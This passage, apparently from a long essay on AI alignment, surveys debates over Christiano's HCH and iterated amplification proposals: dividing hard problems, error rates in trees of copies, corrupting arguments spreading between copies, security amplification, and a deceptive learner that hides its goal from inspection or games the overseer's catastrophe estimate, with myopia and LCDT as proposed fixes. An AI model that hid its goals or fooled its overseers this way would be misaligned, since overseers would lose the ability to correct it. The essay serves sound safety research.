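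Christiano replied to the sceptic that the knowledge could be divided as well as the work. For instance, one person might work with the theory that reality satisfies constraints A and B, while a second person knows what A involves and a third knows what B involves. He claimed that people can distribute anything they can formalise, including calculus, because intuition only helps them reach conclusions they could reach more slowly by following the formal rules. This is convincing for using calculus once somebody has written down its rules, but less so for discovering it, because nobody yet knows which rules to write.

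Another commenter pointed out that some searches require remembering a great deal at once. What a player learns from one line of moves in a game may change how they should judge all the others, but in HCH the people exploring different lines cannot talk to each other. Christiano replied that Hugh can have copies repeat the work on another line whenever he needs it. This is extremely wasteful in principle, but it takes little compute in practice because training runs only a few nodes at a time. But someone still has to realise that a finding from another line is relevant before they can ask for it.

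### Flashes of insight

Longer lives might not help with discoveries that people cannot explain even after making them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu discussed Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for reaching results by sudden insight. Someone once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and the house x for which the house numbers to the left add up to the same total as those to the right.

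Setting the two totals equal gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

HCH could solve this easily. There are 451 possible values of n, so Hugh could have copies check them all, and one would find that n = 288 and x = 204. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of problems. He explained that as soon as he heard the question, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then he asked himself which one.

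Zhu agreed that people can check results like Ramanujan's by reasoning in explicit steps, because mathematicians have confirmed most of his claims. But Zhu knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned as Ramanujan did, and doubted that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions behind his results.

Christiano's general answer to this kind of problem was to replace insight with search, with many copies proposing solutions and others evaluating them. The size of the tree limits what blind search can find. If each of the billion people on the bottom level of cousin_it's tree checks 100 candidates, they cover 10¹¹ in total, which is enough for every text of seven characters, using 26 letters and a space, but not for every text of eight.

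The proposals therefore have to be good guesses, and Christiano suggested drawing them from ideas a human might have. If Hugh has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a continued fraction on a given day, a billion independent attempts would produce about a thousand successes. If he has no chance, because the idea needs concepts he can't acquire in a day, more copies won't help. The tree also needs a way to recognise the right proposal without falling for a persuasive wrong one, which matters as much for safety as for capability.

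Zhu originally asked whether HCH could know everything known by an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. A commenter thought HCH would have to work out how the theorem-prover functions and then reproduce its reasoning, and warned that this could take far more computation than running the theorem-prover. If the steps required grew with the square of the computation's length, for example, understanding a million-step computation would take a trillion steps. Someone else suggested that in one application HCH could reject any computation it could not understand within a fixed multiple of that computation's running time. This would limit the work, but HCH might then have to reject the most original results.

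### Skills that people cannot put into words

In *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis*, a soldier who visits the alchemist knows Julius Caesar's histories almost by heart but isn't as good a general as Caesar. He might learn some of Caesar's ability to read a battlefield by training with him for years, but Caesar could not simply tell him how to read one.

HCH has an advantage over the soldier, because every node is Hugh and starts with all of Hugh's skills. It has trouble with skills that take longer than a day to acquire, and with existing skills that only work on a whole problem. Christiano acknowledged the second difficulty and credited Wei Dai with a tight argument for it. A person may only be able to do a task when given the same kind of input they learned it from. For example, a radiologist may spot a tumour at a glance in a full scan, but not if each copy of the radiologist reads a sentence about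 one small square of it.

Christiano accepted that HCH could recover such a skill only by learning the task from scratch, which would include gathering any facts about the world that the skill depended on. He did not think this defeated the proposal, because he never expected HCH to supply facts. He cared about whether people who had never learned the task would, in the limit, work out how to do it. But a system that had to rediscover radiology before it could read a scan would struggle to compete with one trained directly on scans, even if Christiano's question is the right one to ask about the ideal tree.

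### Wentworth's argument from real organisations

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that we already have plenty of evidence about dividing up hard problems, because companies and governments try to do it every day. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and thought it was hopeless for much the same reasons that real bureaucracies disappoint people. He described this as a one-sided statement of his intuitions and said his considered views were usually kinder.

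One of Wentworth's examples was a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know much about law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants the contract to achieve. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could write code did far better than a designer working with an engineer. People have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he thought they still had no good general solution.

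Wentworth blamed these failures on a shortage of good coordination and good interfaces, meaning clear boundaries that let people work on one part of a problem without knowing much about the others. He did not blame selfishness, since he thought most bureaucrats honestly try to help. A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams agreed, saying that ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with much the same understanding of the whole. The commenter said a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers would not have found.

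Wentworth accepted that some problems divide well, such as those handled by production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods. But he objected that an alignment strategy based on division has to divide nearly everything, including the subproblems it creates, and that a single indivisible subproblem could ruin it. This objection is too strong as stated, because an indivisible subproblem does harm only if it is too large for one person to finish in a day.

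### Shared values and free labour

Wei Dai, although sceptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists mostly explain wasted effort in firms and markets by people's differing interests, but the nodes in HCH have the same values. They also cost nothing in the ideal tree, so Hugh can assign as many copies as he likes to coordination. Dai asked why shared values and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

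Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people that had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everybody wanted the same thing. He thought the main difficulty was information. Another commenter described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where residents spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Everyone already trusted each other to report honestly, but the price still saved a lot of work because each person could see from it how much their risks harmed the others. Dai answered that this kind of work is a burden for a household but not for a tree with free labour.

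Wentworth also argued that if more coordinators would solve the problem, organisations would spend much more of their budgets on them. He acknowledged that managers might avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence, and that particularly good coordinators are very expensive. Both factors would make companies a poor guide to HCH.

Rohin Shah also emphasised that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while the designers of HCH can develop an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy without further effort. Wentworth found this persuasive, but said that if it was the reason to expect HCH to succeed, researchers should urgently test it with people. He was not persuaded by Shah's point that HCH could be vastly larger than any real organisation, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size helps only if larger groups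 do at least slightly better than smaller ones.

Hugh can have a million copies prepare the best possible summary of what the others found, but he still has only one day at the top of the tree to understand it. Dai's reply is therefore stronger for problems where coordination takes a lot of work than for problems where one person has to understand many parts at once.

### Lifetimes, messages and division

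These examples depend on different limits, which we can separate by imagining changes to the tree.

| Task | If each person had years | If people could share any amount of material |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing Hessian-free optimization | Hugh could learn calculus first, which would probably help a great deal | Hugh would still have only a day to read it |
| Finding a tumour from descriptions of small squares | Little help if he still saw only descriptions | Hugh could look at the whole scan |
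| Writing a contract with a separate owner and lawyer | The owner could study law, but then there would be no division | The owner and lawyer can already talk freely |
| Finding Ramanujan's continued fraction | Uncertain, since other mathematicians have had whole careers | Little help if nobody has the idea |

Yudkowsky's challenge is mostly about short lifetimes, and the scan is about narrow messages. Wentworth's contract is better evidence that dividing the work is itself a limit, because the owner and lawyer have had long careers and can discuss the contract for as long as they can afford. Ramanujan's case may not depend on any of these limits, because if Hugh lacks the necessary talent, his copies may not supply it however they are arranged.

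A designer can relax one limit by tightening another. If each person had a month instead of a day, Hugh could learn more and the tree would need fewer divisions, but each training example would take thirty times as much human work. Pointers relax the limit on messages, which may be why Christiano included them in his guess about general relativity. They don't help when a person has to read most of the material to have the right idea.

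### What intuitions can settle

In *Epistemology of HCH*, Shimi treated people's intuitions about enlightened judgment as the data that a philosophical account of it should fit. Intuitions are weaker evidence about whether a tree of people could invent an algorithm, because that is a question of fact and an intuition about it is only a prediction. Christiano's prediction about when demonstrations would appear was too optimistic.

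Wentworth expected a small team of his own copies to do far better than he could alone. But he saw reason to be cautious about this expectation, because he suspected that most people believe a society of their own copies would work better than existing societies, and that most of them are wrong. Shah also expected copies of himself to do well if they had time to develop a way of working together.

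Thought experiments can show what follows from exact assumptions, but not how many real subjects fit those assumptions. For example, if nobody can split a subject and everyone must learn all of it first, the alchemists' limit holds no matter how many people take part. One convincing way to divide a problem would show that it can be divided, but failing to think of one is only weak evidence that it can't be.

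A convincing division of a problem can mislead if its author already knows the answer. The subtraction that gave 2 and 3 looks like an easy step towards Hessian-free optimization only to someone who knows the method and is working backwards from it. In a fair test, people who do not know the solution would have to choose their own sub-questions.

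## Thought experiments on whether the tree stays aligned and reliable

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that a tree of people that could invent a training algorithm would still be dangerous if nobody in it could tell what the algorithm was for. He had asked Christiano what the full tree would look like before training compressed it into a model. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass messages to each other, with no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

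### Good people who each see one step

The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the replies make sense to Chinese readers outside. Searle argued that since the person does not understand Chinese, the whole system doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even if the person can't. By the same reasoning, a system can lack the good intentions of the people in it. For example, if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the person inside can't ask for a favourite dish because they don't understand the symbols.

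Yudkowsky argues that people's values can only guide what they understand. Suppose good people operate a Turing machine by hand, and each may write a different symbol if the prescribed one would do harm. This freedom doesn't help, because none of them knows what the machine is computing. A system of aligned parts is therefore not always aligned, so Yudkowsky asked which narrower assumption Christiano was relying on.

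Christiano replied that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures", meaning processes in the system that push towards something people don't want. He would start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such a process, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, which would leave the original problem unsolved.

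*Universality and Security Amplification* describes one way this could happen. Someone splits a request into two sensible-sounding questions: what does the user want, and which action is best by those values? Suppose the user manages Hugh's clinic. One copy of Hugh reports that she wants short waits, low costs and few complaints. Another copy searches for the plan that does best on this list, and finds that the clinic should stop registering people with chronic illnesses. The first copy never sees the plan, and the second doesn't know that the list was only a rough summary. Hugh at the root would reject this plan at once, but he might miss the harm in one that took a week to understand.

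Christiano's reply therefore requires Hugh to recognise which ways of dividing a task create a harmful search. Christiano said that being sensible is not enough for this. He thought an extremely cautious person might conceivably manage it, but he was mainly counting on better theory.

### Small error rates in large trees

A tree can also fail because somebody slips. If each person asks ten questions, a tree of four levels has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. Suppose each node makes a mistake with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

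0.999¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33.

Two in three trees would contain at least one mistake, even though each person is right 999 times in 1,000. Some of these mistakes would do no damage, because someone higher up might notice them or not need the faulty reply.

If three copies do each step and vote on the result, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them err, which has a probability of about 0.000003. The chance that every step in the tree is right rises to about 99.7%. This takes 3,333 people instead of 1,111, provided the three copies share replies to their sub-questions. Larger trees need more votes per step. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion nodes, three votes would still leave about 3,300 errors, but seven would give a 96% chance of none.

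Counting votes is easy for sums because correct answers match, but three honest people asked how to shorten the clinic's queues may write three different plans. Christiano wanted a method that also works for such questions and protects against bad intentions as well as slips. He called the problem reliability amplification, which means combining several people who are probably "corrigible" into a group that is more likely to be corrigible. A corrigible person is honest and cooperative, and helps others notice and correct mistakes. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and he wanted a group that would feel it on only one day in a billion.

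In his scheme, three agents discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for all the proposals they approve of, and the procedure picks at random from those with the most votes. If 1% of agents are malicious, about 0.03% of groups contain two or more of them, and we can assume these groups fail. About 2.9% contain exactly one. If the two honest members can't tell good proposals from bad, the malicious proposal wins a third of the time, and the group is no safer than one person. If it wins only one time in ten, the overall failure rate drops to about 0.3%.

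This works only if the three have similar abilities, since a much cleverer malicious agent could persuade the others. The discussion takes time they could have spent on the question, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable. In a long task, the honest agents also need a shared plan they can continue if its author turns out to be the malicious one. Christiano hoped to alternate this procedure with ordinary amplification so that reliability and capability both improved over time. He thought this quite plausible but not certain, and said that cascading failures could be a fatal problem if it didn't work.

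### Copies that fail together

The 99.7% figure assumes independent errors, but copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. If a tenth of the errors are shared in this way, voting still removes almost all the others, but the tree has only about an 89% chance of being error-free. Adding more copies would not raise that to 90%.

Shared weaknesses matter even more when a message can change what Hugh is trying to do. Christiano calls such a message, or a series of them, an "attack". If a clever argument would convince Hugh to sabotage the group, it would also convince ten copies of him. An attack might also be blackmail, such as an apparently sound proof that someone will simulate Hugh and torture the simulation unless he gives a certain answer. Or it might be a meaningless string of words that exploits a quirk of the human brain. Nobody has shown that such a string exists, but people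 have read only a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders describes how an attack could spread after corrupting a single agent. Suppose someone on the third level of the four-level tree comes across a corrupting argument and includes it in his reply. The Hugh above him reads it after asking five of his ten questions. An arithmetic mistake in the reply would only give this Hugh a wrong number. But if the argument persuades him, he can include it in his other five questions, which will spread it to five more people and the fifty below them, and in his answer to the root.

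The argument could enter by chance, or someone could plant it in the original question. An opponent could also send a harmless-looking message that leads the people in the tree to work out the corrupting argument for themselves. Larger trees are more likely to include an attack. If one question in a trillion contained one, a ten-level tree would probably have none, but a fourteen-level tree would have about eleven.

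### How much each person should read

One defence is to give each person too little text to contain an attack. Christiano calls the aim security amplification, which means building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He needed a measure of how complex a question is, so he imagined a person making up questions at random. If µ(Q) is the chance of producing the question Q, its complexity in bits is

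k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

A question that turns up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits. If people can keep dividing complex questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, nobody has to read an attack.

Pieces can be simpler than the whole because many questions share them. "When did this happen?" is useful for finding out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, and also whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. In Christiano's random process, the person spends half the time picking a question and then taking one of its sub-questions. If M equally likely questions lead to the sub-question Q′, and each has N sub-questions, then

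µ(Q′) ≥ M × µ(Q) / 2N.

With 16 sub-questions per question, Q′ is simpler than Q if more than 32 questions lead to it. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and hoped somebody would find a better one.

He then estimated how much text is safe. One person who generates a question every 30 seconds could test about 200,000 a year for attacks, and ten people could test two million. If they chose the more suspicious candidates, they might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by picking at random. He therefore thought it feasible to check whether 100 million random questions contained an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and he expected to find none. He felt "pretty safe" with 10⁸ possible questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that this range corresponds roughly to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

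Saunders gave the names "low-bandwidth" and "high-bandwidth" to overseers who do and do not have such a limit.

| | High-bandwidth overseer | Low-bandwidth overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What one person reads | As much as they can in 15 minutes to a day | Only items from a fixed, limited set, such as very short phrases |
| What happens to long material | The person reads it, or a summary of it | The person passes it on to copies without looking at it |
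| Main safety problem | One corrupting text can spread through the tree | People may assemble a harmful plan without seeing it |
| Main limit on ability | Tasks must divide into pieces one person can finish | Tasks must divide into pieces of a few words |

To show that tiny pieces might be enough, Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what is in a picture. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that an ear is pointed because two lines meet at about 60 degrees. If they still disagree at the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily, and that a tree could classify the picture by following the same steps from the pixels up. But both debaters could see the whole picture when choosing what to say, which nobody in a low-bandwidth tree can do.

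These limits make the tree much less capable. A low-bandwidth Hugh translating a French sentence is in the same position as the radiologist who gets a scan in small pieces. If the limits are tight enough, the tree may have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted such losses as long as the tree could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts, safely. He described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. Saunders pointed out that designers could replace this person with a table listing the right response to every permitted input. The tree's other abilities have to come from how its designers divide up tasks, so they would need explicit methods for thinking about difficult questions, including philosophical ones.

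Narrow messages may make the tree less safe as well as less able. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that people probably know things about understanding others that they can't put into words, as they do about translation. If they can only use this knowledge when they see a whole task, an overseer who sees a few words may not be corrigible enough. This also weakens Hubinger's case, because what we know about people is little help in predicting how someone's kindness or common sense would work on three words at a time.

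Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach when he realised that Christiano had low-bandwidth oversight in mind. He thought high-bandwidth oversight might still be useful for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers looked for something better. They would need to know how far they could scale it before it failed.

### A conscientious person may ignore the question

Limiting what Hugh reads doesn't help if his good intentions make him unreliable. Joe Collman first made this argument about debate, in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" One debater answers "4". The other describes a way to make human extinction less likely, and argues convincingly that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences may choose the second answer, regardless of the instructions.

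*Epistemology of HCH* points out that an altruistic Hugh would face the same temptation, and his reply may not have room for both answers. A person asked to add two numbers seldom has anything better to offer than the sum, but someone with a billion helpers might. Collman expected this to become a practical problem soon after a system is better than its users at deciding what they should ask next. Its replies would probably drift from the question gradually, first clarifying and extending it, and only later ignoring it.

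One objection is that Hugh could answer the question and wait for someone to ask about the more important matter. Collman replied that waiting could lose a great deal if the future could be very large. By his rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second permanently out of our reach, and delay in preventing extinction loses far more. Even if Hugh rejects these figures, any other argument for urgency that convinces him would give him a reason not to wait.

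A reader objected that a judge could learn from the second debater's plan and still mark "4" as correct. Collman's argument depends on the judge also caring about how the decision will train the debaters to act in future. The objection is less helpful for HCH because it gives only one answer.

The temptation is probably weaker inside the tree than at the root. A Hugh near the bottom can work out that the person above him shares his values and needs the sum for some reason, whereas the Hugh at the root writes to people outside the tree, whose priorities he may think are mistaken. Collman similarly expected less trouble in debates where each judge sees only one small step, because the argument for breaking the rules may be in a step that judge doesn't see.

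Collman left open the possibility that a system which ignores questions is aligned, since it might be doing what its users would want if they knew more. But if an aligned system sometimes ignores questions, its users can't treat an irrelevant reply as a sign that something has gone wrong. A Hugh who had fallen for a corrupting argument might also claim to be serving a higher purpose.

Collman considered using a strict rule-follower, whom he called "Kant 2.0". This person might reject the rules after hearing a good enough argument. If he didn't, his inflexible values would shape all the answers. Allowing only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would remove most of the practical problem, but people would need many questions to get an answer that nobody had listed in advance. This restriction could even be unsafe if the right response was to point out a mistake in the question.

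### Ideas that win by persuading

The tree can favour persuasive ideas over true ones even without a deliberate attack. In a ten-level tree, nine people have to pass on an idea from the bottom before it reaches the user. Suppose each person passes on a true but dull idea 80% of the time, and a false but appealing one 95% of the time. The true idea reaches the user about 13% of the time, and the false one about 63%. Christiano listed this kind of selection as one of two main ways a corrigible group could become incorrigible, because the patterns that spread best might come to pursue ends of their own. He thought the methods for making groups reliable and secure could probably solve the problem, but he found it confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

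Yudkowsky worried about a stronger form of selection, similar to the search through every possible plan for the clinic. He expected that a search much smarter than the people whose approval it optimized for would manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the purpose, and said amplification had to improve ability without such a search.

The most durable bad ideas may be those that suit Hugh's temperament, rather than strange strings of words that brainwash him. A strange string would have to survive every rewording on its way up, whereas Hugh will readily repair an idea he finds appealing. If he has a weakness for elegant theories, each copy may make a theory slightly more elegant and less true. The self-reinforcing answers that satisfy M = Amp(M) are an extreme case. Asking many copies for arguments that would change his mind may not help, because he is likely to receive the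 ones that appeal to him most.

Human researchers differ from one another, can talk at length, and remember what happened when they tried an idea, whereas the nodes in HCH all have the same temperament, exchange shorter messages, and start fresh each time. These differences weaken one defense of HCH, which is that if bad ideas would lead copies of the researchers astray, they might lead the researchers astray too, so we would lose little by trusting the copies.

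### Instructions, training and the choice of people

Designers could tell the people in the tree to refuse dangerous tasks and report that they cannot answer safely. The list of dangerous tasks might include considering threats and settling political disputes, as well as running programs that nobody understands, which Hubinger bans. A long list would rule out some of the most important uses of HCH, such as help with moral questions. Hugh might also think that breaking the rules is right in some case, and a faithful imitation of him would break them too.

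Training can make Hugh harder to fool. Before he answers any questions, the designers could brief him on every known kind of manipulation and have a separate team search for texts that still corrupt him. Christiano thought designers could probably strengthen the overseer against attacks found by such a search. He has also suggested having some nodes check others' work for signs of corruption. One checker for every node would roughly double the computation. If the checker is another Hugh who reads the same argument, it may corrupt him too, so he would have to judge from indirect signs or have a different background.

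This is a reason to use several people instead of copies of one. Suppose an argument would corrupt one person in ten, and the designers do not know which. If every node is the same randomly chosen person, the argument has a 10% chance of corrupting all of them. If three different people vote on each step, it corrupts a majority only 2.8% of the time. Without voting, variety can increase the risk, since an attacker who can reach many different people needs only one to give in.

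The people also have to be trustworthy to begin with. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher, "reasonably aligned", and would trust them with enormous power because he expected them to give it back. But he wanted evidence that a good person would stay good under the strange conditions of the tree, and he thought even a hundred sufficiently trustworthy people would be very hard to find. Christiano replied that needing a million people would not rule out the approach, because he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what those people would have to do.

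## What could go wrong in the learner that imitates HCH

Suppose the designers have chosen good people and instructed them well, so that HCH is a safe target and the training objective is outer aligned at optimum. They still have to train a model M, which will match Hugh's answers only approximately, and only on questions like those it has seen. Many of the differences would be harmless slips. But M could answer well throughout training while pursuing a different goal, and the loss would not reveal this because it depends only on M's answers.

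### X and only X

Yudkowsky described one form of the problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Suppose a developer wants a program with property X, the ability to solve a Rubik's Cube. X is easy to test by running the program on thousands of scrambled cubes and counting its moves. But the program might also have a property Y, such as making the computer's memory chips emit mobile phone signals, which the cube tests cannot detect and the developer may never think to look for. The developer wants a program made for "X-and-only-X", and nobody knows a simple loss function for that. A less careful team can train on the cube tests alone. Yudkowsky found it extremely plausible that difficulties of this general kind would add two years to a careful project.

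Christiano described the cause slightly differently, saying that reinforcement learning selects an agent only for X, but the agent may itself be pursuing Y, in which case its outputs serve both X and Y.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If M produced exactly the programs Hugh would write, and Hugh doesn't hide phone signals in his, then M's would contain none either, and no one would have to list the possible Ys in advance. This was the idea in Christiano's work that most interested Yudkowsky.

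The protection may disappear quickly once imitation is inexact, depending on how M differs from the person. Yudkowsky would still trust a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, provided the designers knew this was the only difference. He would not trust one whose output was merely close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, because a clever adversary could fit a great deal of harm into a small numerical gap. A model that merely looks human to a human judge gives no protection at all against any Y that the judge can't detect. Amplification makes this worse, since M learns from a person who is consulting an earlier imitation, and Yudkowsky wanted evidence that good character would survive in imitations of imitations too. (Distillation can also pass on traits that no reader can see in the training text, as later experiments found.)

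### Imitating someone takes more than their ability

Yudkowsky also claimed that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century player, than one whose games a scholar could not distinguish from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that imitated Hugh perfectly would need all of Hugh's abilities in addition to its own, and Yudkowsky expected it to be a superintelligence.

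If he is right, other developers could build dangerous AI well before anyone could build the imitator. The designers would also need to trust a very powerful system before amplification had made it any more trustworthy. Yudkowsky thought they couldn't even let such a system choose which questions to ask people, which conflicts with the active learning that Hubinger relies on to make training practical.

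Christiano had once suggested a way to use predictors that nobody trusts. Designers would train perhaps a million different ones, in the hope that at least one was honest, and consult a real person whenever their predictions differed enough. Yudkowsky worked out what this might cost. Suppose a dishonest predictor matches an honest one except that it reserves a millionth of its probability for harmful replies. Each real answer then counts against it by a factor of only 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n answers, the odds in favour of the honest predictor have grown by about

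e^(n / 1,000,000),

which takes seven million answers to reach 1,000 to 1. If each answer is a day of someone's work, that is about 19,000 years of work, and Yudkowsky would double it, because among a million bad predictors some will be lucky. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce the cost to a fixed number of samples per bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons, and agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be hopeless. He thought even a tenfold one almost was.

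Christiano agreed that nobody can rely on perfect imitation. He expected his imitators to "mess up all over the place", and wanted to make sure that being less capable would not make them malicious. His plan relied on informed oversight, in which a smarter agent watches a weaker one and can partly see how it thinks. For instance, the two might share parameters, with one producing the action and the other explaining it. The overseer should then notice the phone signals because it can see that the weaker agent planned them. Christiano also needed ways to find the situations in which an agent is most likely to do harm, or to prove that it won't do harm. He said that if someone convinced him that either of these was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

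### Having the previous model help inspect the next

The danger that most concerned Hubinger was a deceptive model, meaning one that has some goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and gives the expected answers so that training leaves its goal alone. He proposed two safeguards. In the first, intermittent oversight, inspections take place between rounds of training:

1. Train M₂ to imitate Hugh while he consults M₁.
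2. Before Hugh starts consulting M₂, have him inspect it with M₁'s help. He uses transparency tools, which show something of what a network is computing, and tries inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If he finds nothing wrong, let him consult M₂, and train M₃ to imitate the result. If he finds something, repair the model or try another approach.

Hugh inspects M₂ with help from M₁, and M₂ learned to imitate exactly this combination, so the overseer is at least as strong as the target. It may still be weaker than M₂, which must do the same work with much less computation to be worth training and may become more capable by finding shortcuts. Even a stronger overseer could fail if hiding a goal is easier than finding one. If M₂ becomes deceptive halfway through a round, it has the rest of the round to disguise its reasoning. A flaw that Hugh misses in M₁ could be worse still, because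 M₁ then helps him inspect M₂.

The second safeguard, relaxed adversarial training, makes the inspection part of the training. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains on them. The relaxed version does not need the exact input. The overseer estimates how likely M is to do something catastrophic, and training tries to reduce that estimate along with the imitation loss:

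Total loss(M) = Loss(M) + λ × C(M).

C(M) is the probability of catastrophe according to Amp(M), and λ sets its weight. Hubinger hopes that training will push M away from deception from the start, so that it never becomes deceptive. The final target should still be HCH, as long as some model can both imitate HCH perfectly and convince the overseer that it is safe.

C(M) is only the overseer's opinion, so training can lower it without making M safer. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of catastrophe at 4%, and would lower that estimate to 1% after either of two small changes to M's parameters, one that removes the dangerous tendency and one that hides it. Both changes improve the loss equally, so training will make whichever is easier to find. Hubinger called this risk overfitting the oversight signal. He thought it an open question whether relaxed adversarial training would make models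 more or less transparent on balance.

Approval-based training might increase the risk, because a model that gains from fooling Hugh about its answers may also gain from hiding facts from him during an inspection. Hubinger acknowledged that the training could instead reduce the risk if it made M a more helpful adviser, and so made Hugh a better overseer.

### Myopia

Since deception may be very hard to detect directly, Hubinger suggested checking for a simpler property that rules it out. His main candidate was myopia, which here means choosing answers for how closely they match HCH's, not for their consequences.

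Suppose Hugh asks M how to shorten the clinic's queues. A myopic M gives the answer it predicts HCH would give. A non-myopic M might give the same answer because it expects good answers to keep training from changing its parameters until it can pursue another goal. Only the non-myopic M has a reason to behave differently once training ends. A model whose only goal is to match HCH in its present answer has no reason to deceive, because the benefit of deception comes later.

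M is myopic in how it chooses answers, but the answers can still be far-sighted. If HCH recommends a ten-year plan for the clinic, M will repeat it, even if the plan is harmful. M probably also has to do some planning internally to predict what careful planners would say. An overseer who finds signs of planning in the network must therefore work out whether it is part of M's model of Hugh or M's own planning.

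Shimi and Hubinger suggested a more exact kind of myopia, "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT), in a 2021 post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory predicts what each action would cause and picks the action with the best results. An LCDT agent does the same, except that it assumes its decision cannot affect what any other agent does. It removes every link in its causal model from its own decision to other agents' decisions, and predicts those decisions from what it expected before deciding.

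If a false but reassuring cost estimate would lead Hugh to give M more influence, an ordinary planner sees an advantage in telling him the lie. An LCDT agent sees none, because it expects Hugh to act the same way whatever it tells him. It also treats its future self as another agent, which stops it from planning to behave well now so that a later version can misbehave.

An LCDT agent would manage people badly, because it would see no point in asking anyone to do anything. But predicting what a tree of people would say doesn't require influencing anyone, so LCDT suits the imitation of HCH. The approach depends heavily on M classifying people as agents. If M modelled Hugh as a complicated machine, the links to him would stay in place and the lie would look useful again. The designers would also need a way to train a model to decide this way and to confirm that it does.

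### Cohen's case that imitators are probably safe

Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people have exaggerated these dangers. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people extremely poorly and be easy to tell apart from them. Since training pushes the AI to be indistinguishable from people, they say that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to justify every step.

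Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the danger, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking over the whole. One comes from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that anything able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. They answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict how someone would order computers by email, M may work out which emails to write, but doing so doesn't send them.

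Yudkowsky also argues that a part of M that decides what to think about next might seize resources on Earth to improve M's predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only observed its choices affecting the computation it belongs to. The simplest theory that fits those observations is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to affect anything outside it. If they are right, training would also be unlikely to produce the model in Ofer's example, which hacks the computer it runs on before giving perfect answers, though such a model remains conceivable.

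A third argument, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler idea and pursue X by extreme means. This would be harmless for Hugh's sums, since his answers are the correct ones. Cohen and Hutter reply that M must explain all its data, which is full of human effort that falls well short of the best possible. A theory that people plan perfectly in a few special situations but act like ordinary humans in the rest would be oddly complicated.

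They give two replies to Hubinger's worry about deceptive models. First, a deceptive M needs to believe that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its current answers affect how training changes it, and that its later answers will affect the world. They doubt that M would acquire these beliefs, because predicting Hugh's next answer requires none of them. Second, they argue that training would remove the deception. One part of the network must predict what Hugh would say, and during training the deceptive part can do nothing useful except approve that prediction. Because approval takes no intelligence, training should gradually turn the deceptive part into something that always approves, or find another use for its parameters. They admit that this argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

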